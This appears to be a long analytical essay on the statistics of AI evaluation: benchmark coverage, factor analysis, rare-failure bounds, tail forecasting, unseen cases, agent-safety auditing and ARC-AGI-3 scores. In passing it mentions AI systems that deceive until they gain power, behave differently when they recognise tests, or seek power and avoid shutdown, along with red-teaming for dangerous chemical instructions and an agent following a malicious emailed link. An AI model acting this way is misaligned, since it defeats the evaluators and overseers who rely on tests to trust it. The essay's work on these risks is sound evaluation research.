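Arvan uses chess as an example of complexity because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. But chess also shows that results can be predictable even when the space of possible games is huge. Chess programs have played only a tiny fraction of those games, yet anyone can safely predict that a leading program will beat a club player.

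This answers the argument for cases that evaluators can sample, but it has two limits. First, the sample has to come from the population that the system will meet, and nobody can sample situations in which an AI system has power over humanity. Second, attackers choose their requests deliberately. A password-reset assistant might make a mistake on only one request in a million, but an attacker who finds that request can send it every time.

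### What part of American work do benchmarks cover?

To judge how well tests represent probable cases, we need some description of what people do. For paid work, the US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared this list with 29 AI benchmarks. A language model matched each benchmark item to the O*NET tasks it represented, and human experts checked the method on some of the benchmarks. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five benchmark items match it.

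Of the 18,797 tasks, 924 (4.9%) passed this threshold. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had any covered tasks, and six of the 22 families of occupations had none. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
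| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells evaluation and training data. In November 2026, its chief executive announced $750 million in new funding, partly to expand its AI evaluations (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor also left out of the map saturated benchmarks and those that only ask questions without setting a task, and it limited the number from each job family. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is.

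The true coverage is therefore probably higher than 4.9%, but the imbalance between occupations seems real. Mercor found that benchmarks covered many of the lawyers' tasks that AI might do, but hardly any of the similar tasks done by legal secretaries and court clerks. A separate project, *AI Agents for Human Work*, finds that benchmarks for AI agents focus on programming, although 92.4% of employment is in other kinds of work.

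The O*NET list is incomplete. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports on Stanford interviews with 132 workers in six occupations, which revealed 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, or about 13 per occupation. O*NET lists an average of about 20 tasks per occupation, so the omissions could be substantial, although the interviews may have divided work into smaller pieces than O*NET does.

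Five items for every task on the O*NET list would come to about 94,000, and larger benchmarks already exist, so an unbounded task space does not explain these gaps. But each listed task is a broad category. "Advise clients concerning business transactions", one of the tasks listed for lawyers, covers a practically endless variety of cases, and five items would be a very small sample. Covering the whole list would therefore still leave almost every individual case untested.

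### Do a few abilities explain most scores?

Low coverage would matter less if a few underlying abilities determined how well a model did on every task. An evaluator could then measure those abilities and predict results on untested tasks. Evaluators can look for such abilities with factor analysis, which takes the scores of many models on many tests and finds a smaller number of quantities, called factors, that account for most of the differences in scores between models.

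In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation between 19 models. In human intelligence tests, the largest factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

Studies of more models usually find a lower share. It was 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 66% for 591 models in an earlier study that Krakauer cites. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a share of almost 70% and up to three factors distinguishable from chance. The average correlation between tests also varies, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026)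 describes earlier work that put it at only 0.56.

Part of the pattern comes from general progress. Newer models are better than older ones at most things, so scores on different tests would rise together even if the abilities they measure had little to do with one another. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still high, but some of it may arise because models share much of their training data and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

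Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. But with only four models, even completely unrelated scores would typically produce a share of about 60%, so the last figure is weak evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are insufficient.

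*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of a much larger set of models, more than 4,000 from a public leaderboard. The best description combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers better than the general factor alone, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.90, but some items were still more closely related than it could explain. The paper also reports that as models get larger, their performance can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

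There is good evidence that a model's scores on some benchmarks help predict its scores on similar ones. But a correlation between benchmarks shows how models compare with each other, not how well any of them will do. Suppose three models score 60%, 80% and 98% on one test, and 5%, 10% and 14.5% on another. The correlation is perfect, but the best model fails the second test about six times out of seven, and nobody could have known this from the first test alone.

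Factor analysis also covers only the abilities that its benchmarks measure. None of the benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis measures conduct, and a very capable model could follow either of Arvan's two rules.

### What past behaviour can rule out

Tests can provide some information about a system's future behaviour without fully determining it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that, given some assumptions about the system, an observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions in a new environment.

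They assume that the system uses an internal model of the world to choose whatever it expects to produce the best outcome, and that the observer can measure the outcome the system is trying to improve. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its expectations about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. They call the system weakly predictable if the observer can then rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

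Their main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. A works for all of these patients and B for half of them. The system then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient good blood pressure.

The observer knows what the system expects for the 40%, but not what it expects for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The treatments' results for those patients at their old blood pressure do not settle this. In the case least favourable to A, the system expects A to fail for all of them and B to work for all of them. For a patient about whom nothing else is known, A's smallest possible lead in the system's expectations is

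P_A(good pressure and success) − [P_B(good pressure and success) + P_B(poor pressure)]

In the case least favourable to A, its lead is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the most favourable case, it is 0.8. Without any observations, the lead could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. Watching the system has narrowed that range, but it still includes zero, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the system will choose.

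The prediction improves if the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Suppose that 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, and that the treatments worked at the same rates for them. A's lead would then be at least 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, so the observer could rule out treatment B whatever the system predicts about the drug's effect on the remaining 10%.

This gives a more precise meaning to the idea that a test should resemble real use. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the limit is exact for this kind of change. When the calculation fails to rule out a decision, at least two internal models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices.

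The assumptions exclude some of the most worrying cases. If an agent has learned to move right, an observer who assumed it was trying to get the coin would make the wrong predictions. A model that tells the truth only until it has power also has a different aim from the one its developers measure. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting how a competent system will pursue a known aim than for finding out what its aim is.

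### Every case or a rate

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI assistant and needs to know whether the assistant will reveal one customer's details to another. The bank might want to claim that this will never happen or, more modestly, that it happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests like those the bank received last month.

However many successes a bank's assistant has, the bank cannot conclude that a particular failure will never happen unless it also knows something about how the assistant works. The argument from an unbounded task space is right about this. The theorems of Santos-Grueiro and Pérez-Acle concern claims of the same kind, namely that tests can single out one policy or that a rulebook can approve every safe program.

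By contrast, the bank can test the claim about a rate on a random sample of last month's requests. If the assistant behaves the same way in the test as in use, the results are good evidence about all of last month's requests, however many other requests were possible. To apply the estimate to next month, the bank has to assume that its customers will ask for similar things. The estimate does not cover an attacker who searches for the rare request that works, or a new version of the assistant with access to more accounts.

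Even a low failure rate may be too high. If the assistant handles a million requests a month, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 100 disclosures a month, and showing that the rate is much lower than that takes a far larger test.

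## How much does adding test items buy?

A bank that wants to show that its AI assistant rarely fails needs a large test, but a larger test reduces only part of the error in a score. Let s be a system's score on a test, T its accuracy over the whole test distribution and U its accuracy in use. Then

s − U = (s − T) + (T − U)

The difference s − T is sampling error. The difference T − U is shift error, which comes from the gap between the test distribution and the deployment distribution. With n independent items, the typical size of the total error (its root mean square) is

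√( T(1 − T)/n + (T − U)² )

The number of items appears only in the sampling term. Suppose a system's accuracy is 90% on the test distribution and 79% in use:

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval around a score of 90% | Shift error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.34 points | 87.4–92.6% | 11 points | 11.08 points |
| 5,000 | 0.42 points | 89.2–90.8% | 11 points | 11.01 points |
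| 50,000 | 0.13 points | 89.7–90.3% | 11 points | 11.00 points |

Using a hundred times as many test items cuts the standard error to a tenth but leaves the total error almost unchanged. The larger test may even do harm, because a reader who assumes its narrow confidence interval applies to real use will be more confident in the wrong figure.

A random sample of 14 requests from actual use would have a standard error of 10.9 points, so it would estimate accuracy in use about as well as the 50,000 test items do. A sample of 200 would reduce the error to 2.9 points. This assumes that someone can tell which of the 200 answers are right, which is often the hard part. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that a score of 90% rarely means success on 90% of the tasks in a benchmark's title, partly because builders choose tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check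 automatically. Those tasks are also the cheapest to add, so a benchmark that grows on a fixed budget will probably gain more of the kinds of task it already covers well.

### More of the same, new kinds and harder items

Adding items of the same kind reduces sampling error, which is worthwhile when two models have similar scores. In the earlier example, one model led by 2 points on 500 shared items, but the standard error of the difference was about 1.3 points, so the lead could have been luck. With 5,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.4 points and the same lead would be convincing. More items also provide enough rare cases to score separately. In the test of cows and camels, about five of 500 pictures would show an animal on the wrong background, compared with about 500 of 50,000.

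Adding items of a new kind can reduce shift error. Suppose the 11-point gap arises because a fifth of users' requests include a scanned document. The test has no such items, and the system gets only 35% of these requests right. Its accuracy in use is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 35 = 79%. If the evaluator adds 100 items with scanned documents to the original 500 and gives them a weight of one-fifth, the estimate centres on 79%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Adding 49,500 items of the old kind instead would not remove the shift error. But the evaluator has to know that people send scanned documents, and roughly how often. An evaluator who assumed that a tenth of requests included them would predict 84.5%.

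Harder items let a saturated benchmark separate strong models again. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, shows why a few can be enough. In a common version, the chance that a model solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β))

where θ is the model's ability, β reflects the item's difficulty and α is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The information that one answer gives about θ is α²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. An item that a model has an even chance of solving therefore provides as much information about its ability as 13 equally sharp items that it solves 98% of the time.

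Making a test harder doesn't bring it closer to real use. The scanned documents, for example, might not look hard to the person who sends them. If half of the test consisted of new, harder items that the system solved 50% of the time, its score would be 70%, which is 9 points too low instead of 11 too high. The right proportion of hard items would give exactly 79%, but the match would be a coincidence and would probably disappear with the next model.

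### A hundred questions in place of 14,000

Several studies have measured how much of a large benchmark is redundant. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used the results of models that had already answered all of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions. They sorted the questions into about 100 groups, putting together those that the same models tended to get right or wrong, and picked one question to represent each group. A new model answers only the chosen questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. In a refined version, an item response model also predicts whether the new model would correctly answer the questions it wasn't given.

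For models released over the following weeks, the estimates were off by 1.9 points on average. A random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average for a model that scores 70%, so careful selection roughly halves the error. Most of the reduction in test length comes from sampling itself, rather than careful selection. The standard error on all 14,000 questions is only about 0.4 points, which is more precise than most uses of the score require.

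Later work found less benefit from selecting questions carefully. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than taking a random sample of questions and using regression on earlier models' results to predict the rest. All the methods depended on the new model being similar to the earlier ones, and they became much less accurate for models stronger than those they were fitted to. The paper concludes that prediction fails "just when it is most needed", when the aim is to evaluate a new model of unknown ability. Questions that were interchangeable for earlier models may stop being so as models change.

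Whole benchmarks are partly redundant too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the pattern in the scores, much as one number did in the harmonised rankings of Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt. Five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and the first ARC-AGI) were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The median error was 4.83 points in a stricter trial, which predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release.

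An error of four points is small given how noisy the scores are. According to the paper, repeated runs of one model can differ by 1 to 3 points, and changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5. But a four-point error is too large for comparing the best models. The six models in OpenAI's September figures for GPQA Diamond were all within 3.4 points of each other, and half of the predictions miss by more than that.

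Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be worth running, because a full run can expose a model's particular weaknesses, signs of contamination and trouble with unfamiliar data. Their result concerns existing benchmarks, which are built in many of the same ways. Another benchmark of the same sort will probably add little, but we can't tell from the 133 benchmarks how well the five would predict performance on a kind of work that none of the 133 includes.

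Overlap also limits what a single benchmark can gain by growing. If the results on different items remain slightly correlated after allowing for a model's overall ability, n items are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average remaining correlation. This can never exceed 1/ρ. A forum post, *Enough is enough*, estimates ρ at about 0.0008 for Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, which caps its worth at about 1,263 independent items however many its builders add. By that estimate, 1,000 items are worth about 560, and 10,000 are worth about 1,120. If the items in the 90% example were equally closely related, 50,000 of them would bring the standard error down to about 0.85 points, not 0.13.

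The post describes a quick project, and its other methods put the cap at about 518 and 746, so the exact figure means little. It is more certain that even a tiny correlation matters when there are thousands of items, because more questions on the same topics keep measuring the same strengths and weaknesses.

A small test set that reproduces a large benchmark's score also reproduces its shift error, the error caused by differences between the benchmark and deployment. Evaluators who switch from 14,000 questions to 100 lose little, and could use the resources they save to test cases that neither set contains.

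### How rare a failure can a clean test rule out?

Averages need few items, but rare failures need a great many. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that its assistant discloses customers' details in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, the bank would need 30,000 trials without a failure. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need 3 million, or three months of its requests. A single failure in n trials would raise the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

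Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since a system used a billion times a day would fail 1,000 times daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A model with no failures on 1,000 queries typical of ordinary use could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion daily uses.

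Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software whose chance of failing during a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met that requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would therefore take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

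Part of that obstacle applies only to software that has to run in real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would need only 16 days to check a system that receives one input a month, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A chatbot that answers separate questions is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because a company can run thousands of conversations at once and can afford 3 million short trials.

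Butler and Finelli warn that deciding whether a program's answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. At a minute per answer, checking 3 million answers would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. An AI judge is much faster, but if it raised a false alarm on one answer in a thousand, people would still have 3,000 alarms to investigate. It would also have to recognise nearly all real failures, because a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability if the judge misses some.

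### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

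Real cars will eventually be involved in a fatal crash, and measuring their fatality rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. The relative error depends on the number of deaths observed, so estimating the rate this precisely takes more driving if the cars are safer.

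Ten years later, the smaller of these distances is within reach. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. The company reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. There is necessarily less evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three over that distance. Even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard, and it would combine results from different software versions in places Waymo chose.

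Common failures are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, this is about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance. Fewer ordinary crashes are some reason to expect fewer deaths too, but the crash rate doesn't measure deaths.

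### Even odds after a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the next failure. They start from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The same reasoning applies to trials. A product used a billion times a day reaches 3 million uses in just over four minutes, so if it passed 3 million trials without a failure, there is an even chance that its first failure will come within that time after release.

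People rarely start from complete ignorance, and good reasons to trust a design would improve these odds, but the reasons have to be very strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who can test a system for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure, must practically believe this before testing begins.

Testing can also improve a system, because its developers fix the faults they find, but the gains from further testing shrink over time. Littlewood and Strigini give data for a command-and-control system whose average time to the next failure was about 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364 between those two points, so nearly 12 times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. Testing finds frequent faults first, and each later fix removes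 a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

All these calculations assume that test cases represent actual use. Littlewood and Strigini state this assumption and add that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. The 3/n bound therefore accounts only for sampling error. It does not cover kinds of requests that the test left out, and it fails if the system can recognise tests and behaves differently in them.

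### Forecasting failures from near misses

A developer that can't run a billion trials may be able to get more information from each trial it does run. An ordinary test records only whether a reply was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the fraction of the model's answers that would be harmful if it answered the query many times. A query that has never produced a harmful reply may have a probability of one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and the difference matters when a model answers a very large number of queries.

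Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
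4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed, for an n much larger than the test.
5. Convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, even though a deployment with 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that elicits the behaviour one time in ten.

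Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries meant to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the results for the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of sizes, 72% were.

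A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is narrow enough to distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in a hundred. The forecasts that missed by more than that are more worrying. The average error over all the combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so if 72% of the forecasts were within one order, the others must have been off by more than three on average. In safety work, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

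The method also worked in less adversarial cases. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do when it can act.

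The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested the first assumption over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses covers six. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The method can therefore use a small sample to forecast behaviour over many more queries, but it doesn't reduce shift error.

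Other researchers try to estimate small probabilities of failure directly. The classical technique is to sample from an altered system that fails more often, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines this sort of estimation with steering, which changes a model's behaviour from the inside, to estimate how often a given prompt leads to a harmful reply. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability, which is why the correction is essential.

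A good estimate for one set of prompts may be wrong for another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use an extreme amount of computing resources. The results varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts, so the rate of a rare behaviour is meaningful only once someone specifies what users will ask.

### Kinds of case that have not come up yet

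An evaluator can't score a kind of case that nobody has thought of, but can estimate how often such cases will arise. Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good developed a method for this. Take N cases from actual use, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are N₁ of these, then

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

If 800 of 10,000 logged requests are of kinds that occur only once in the log, about 8% of further requests will be of kinds not yet in the log. We can see why by picking a logged request at random and treating it as the newest. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it occurs only once in the log, which is true of 800 of the 10,000 requests.

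How quickly the 8% falls depends on how common the rarer kinds are. If there were about 3,960 equally common kinds, a log of 10,000 requests would leave 8% unseen, and doubling the log would leave less than 1%. Real requests usually have a long tail, with a few very common kinds and many rare ones. The table compares three cases that all start at 8%. Among the rarer kinds, the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k² in one long-tailed case and 1/k^1.25 in the other.

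| Logged requests | Equally common kinds | Long tail (1/k²) | Longer tail (1/k^1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.8% | 3.2% |

Halving the unseen share takes four times as many requests with the 1/k² tail and 32 times as many with the longer tail. Collecting more data of the same sort eventually turns up new kinds of request, but the number of requests needed to find each one keeps rising.

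The unseen share can include requests that the system handles correctly, so it is not a failure rate. If the system handled half of the unfamiliar requests correctly, the 8% would add 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The unseen share can also be small when the list of possible tasks is endless, as long as most of those tasks almost never come up.

The answer depends on how finely the evaluator sorts requests into kinds. If every different wording counts as its own kind, nearly all kinds occur once and nearly every new request is of an unseen kind. Broad kinds such as "a question about an account" leave very little unseen, but one tested example is then weak evidence about the others of its kind. Kinds are useful when the system behaves similarly within each one, and finding them takes some knowledge of how the system fails.

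AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, make this sorting harder. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods require testers to divide or bound the possibilities well enough for a sample to stand for the whole, though not to list every behaviour. That requirement is harder to meet with an agent because it chooses its own sources and tools. If it also keeps a memory, it may not be the same system a week after the test. Richard and colleagues think that test evidence can still support narrow claims, such as claims about a well-defined set of missions, if the methods for producing it mature.

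### Searching for missing kinds

Good and Turing's method estimates how much is missing but doesn't identify what is missing. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, which looks for kinds of unsafe action that existing safety benchmarks for agents leave out. In its cases, the requests come from ordinary users rather than attackers, and the agent's mistakes cause the harm.

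SafeAudit starts with the tools an agent can use, such as those for reading email or making payments. A language model lists realistic sequences of tool calls and works out where each could go wrong. For example, an agent might find two matching contacts and pick one without telling the user, act on outdated details, or fail to check that an action worked. The model then turns each pattern into test cases with different users, such as a finance chief running a payroll or a charity treasurer paying out grants. In one case, the user asks the agent to reply to an emailed invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from another, possibly malicious one.

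Chen and colleagues turn a benchmark into rules to test whether it already covers a new case. For each unsafe case in the benchmark, a language model writes a short instruction that would have prevented the failure. They reduce these instructions to a compact set that makes the agent safe on the whole benchmark, then add them one by one to the agent's instructions. A new case counts as uncovered if the agent still acts unsafely after every rule. This tests whether the lessons of old cases prevent the new failure, so the researchers don't have to judge whether two cases look alike.

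They applied this to four environments from each of three benchmarks, with 500 new cases per environment. Averaged over the 12 environments, 45% of the cases were uncovered for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers instead asked a language model for unsafe situations, without working through the sequences of tool calls, the figure for GPT-4o-mini was 23%. The systematic search found about twice as many gaps for that model with the same number of cases.

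The paper's main result is that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe patterns, but the rate varies with the agent. For GPT-5 it was only 6.6% to 13.4% in five environments. A stronger model may apply a rule to situations that the rule's wording does not mention, while a weaker model may break a rule even when it clearly covers the case. The percentages are shares of the cases that SafeAudit generated to provoke failures, so they are not estimates of how often an agent will act unsafely in use.

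The AI judge that labelled actions as safe or unsafe is right 91.5% of the time, so its mistakes could account for a good part of an uncovered rate near 10%. A case counted as uncovered only if it looked unsafe after every rule, which would remove some false alarms but not those the judge repeats. In the email environment, replacing the judge with GPT-4.1 lowered the uncovered rate for GPT-4o-mini from 56.4% to 45.8%.

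Chen and colleagues also increased the number of generated cases from 10 to 100 in two environments. The uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. The search may have found most of the gaps, or the language model may have stopped producing new kinds of cases. Generating more cases with the same model could not show which explanation is right.

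## Do renewed tests, adversarial search, evidence from use or proofs reach further?

SafeAudit relied on one language model to invent new cases, and the number of gaps it found eventually levelled off. People might keep the search going for longer, especially if they get a new target each time the system improves. On Dynabench, an online platform launched in 2020, a person writes an example, sees a model's answer at once, and tries to find an example that the model gets wrong but another person would get right. Other people check the successful examples, which developers then use to train a better model. That model becomes the target of the next round.

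### When the loop stops helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how far such a loop can go. Their assumptions are generous. People can find all the current model's errors, and in each round the developers manage to train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the data they have. Each round then has three steps:

1. Train a model on the current data.
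2. Collect the cases of interest that it gets wrong.
3. Mix the original data, in equal parts, with every batch of errors collected so far.

The final system takes a majority vote among the models. Three rounds help a great deal if the original data resemble the cases of interest. The vote of three models fails only where at least two are wrong. Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's errors, so the second model can repeat at most a fraction 2ε of them, and both are wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote's error rate is therefore at most 11ε², which is 0.11% if ε is 1%.

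Further rounds carry no such guarantee. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some situations the error rate never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds are run. This happens because a model can in effect forget older batches, whose share of the data shrinks with each new one. Once the data have 20 equal parts, a model can fail one part completely and still have an error rate of only 5%.

If ε is 1%, the floor is one error in 80,000 cases, far below the three-round guarantee, so under the theorem later rounds could still help. The paper's simulations are better evidence of a practical problem, because the error rate levelled off above zero even though a perfect score was possible. They used CIFAR-10 and a set of sentence pairs, keeping only examples that a model had already labelled correctly. Runs that began badly did not recover.

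Wrong labels make this worse. Suppose 2% of the cases have yes-or-no labels that are effectively random. Any model will disagree with about half of those labels, which is 1% of all cases. If the model also makes real errors on 1% of cases, half of the apparent errors that people collect are noise, and that share grows as the model makes fewer real errors. The SWE-bench Verified audit found the same problem, since more than half of the tasks that a strong model kept failing were faulty.

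Running several loops inside a larger one lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³, but even the smallest version needs nine rounds of human work. The longest loop that Shirali and colleagues knew of had run for 20 rounds.

Their theory is about whether the loop produces better models. The loop is less suited to measuring models, because it collects examples that earlier models got wrong rather than a sample of what users ask. A score of 60% on such a set does not mean that the model fails 40% of the time in use.

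### ARC-AGI and how long novelty lasts

Test builders can also write kinds of tasks that are new to models. The ARC-AGI series, run by the ARC Prize foundation, is the best-known attempt. Its first two versions consist of visual puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version. A year later the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

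ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaced the puzzles with simple games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the foundation released it on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By 2 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

That figure depends on the set-up. In the standard set-up, a model can carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The scores below come from ARC Prize, Faisal and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

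| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different set-ups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much Sol gained from keeping its reasoning. Even within the standard set-up, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is very large. But the set-up can matter more than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extended reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than in the standard set-up at maximum effort. The ranking also depends on the set-up, with Fable 5.2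 leading in one and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other.

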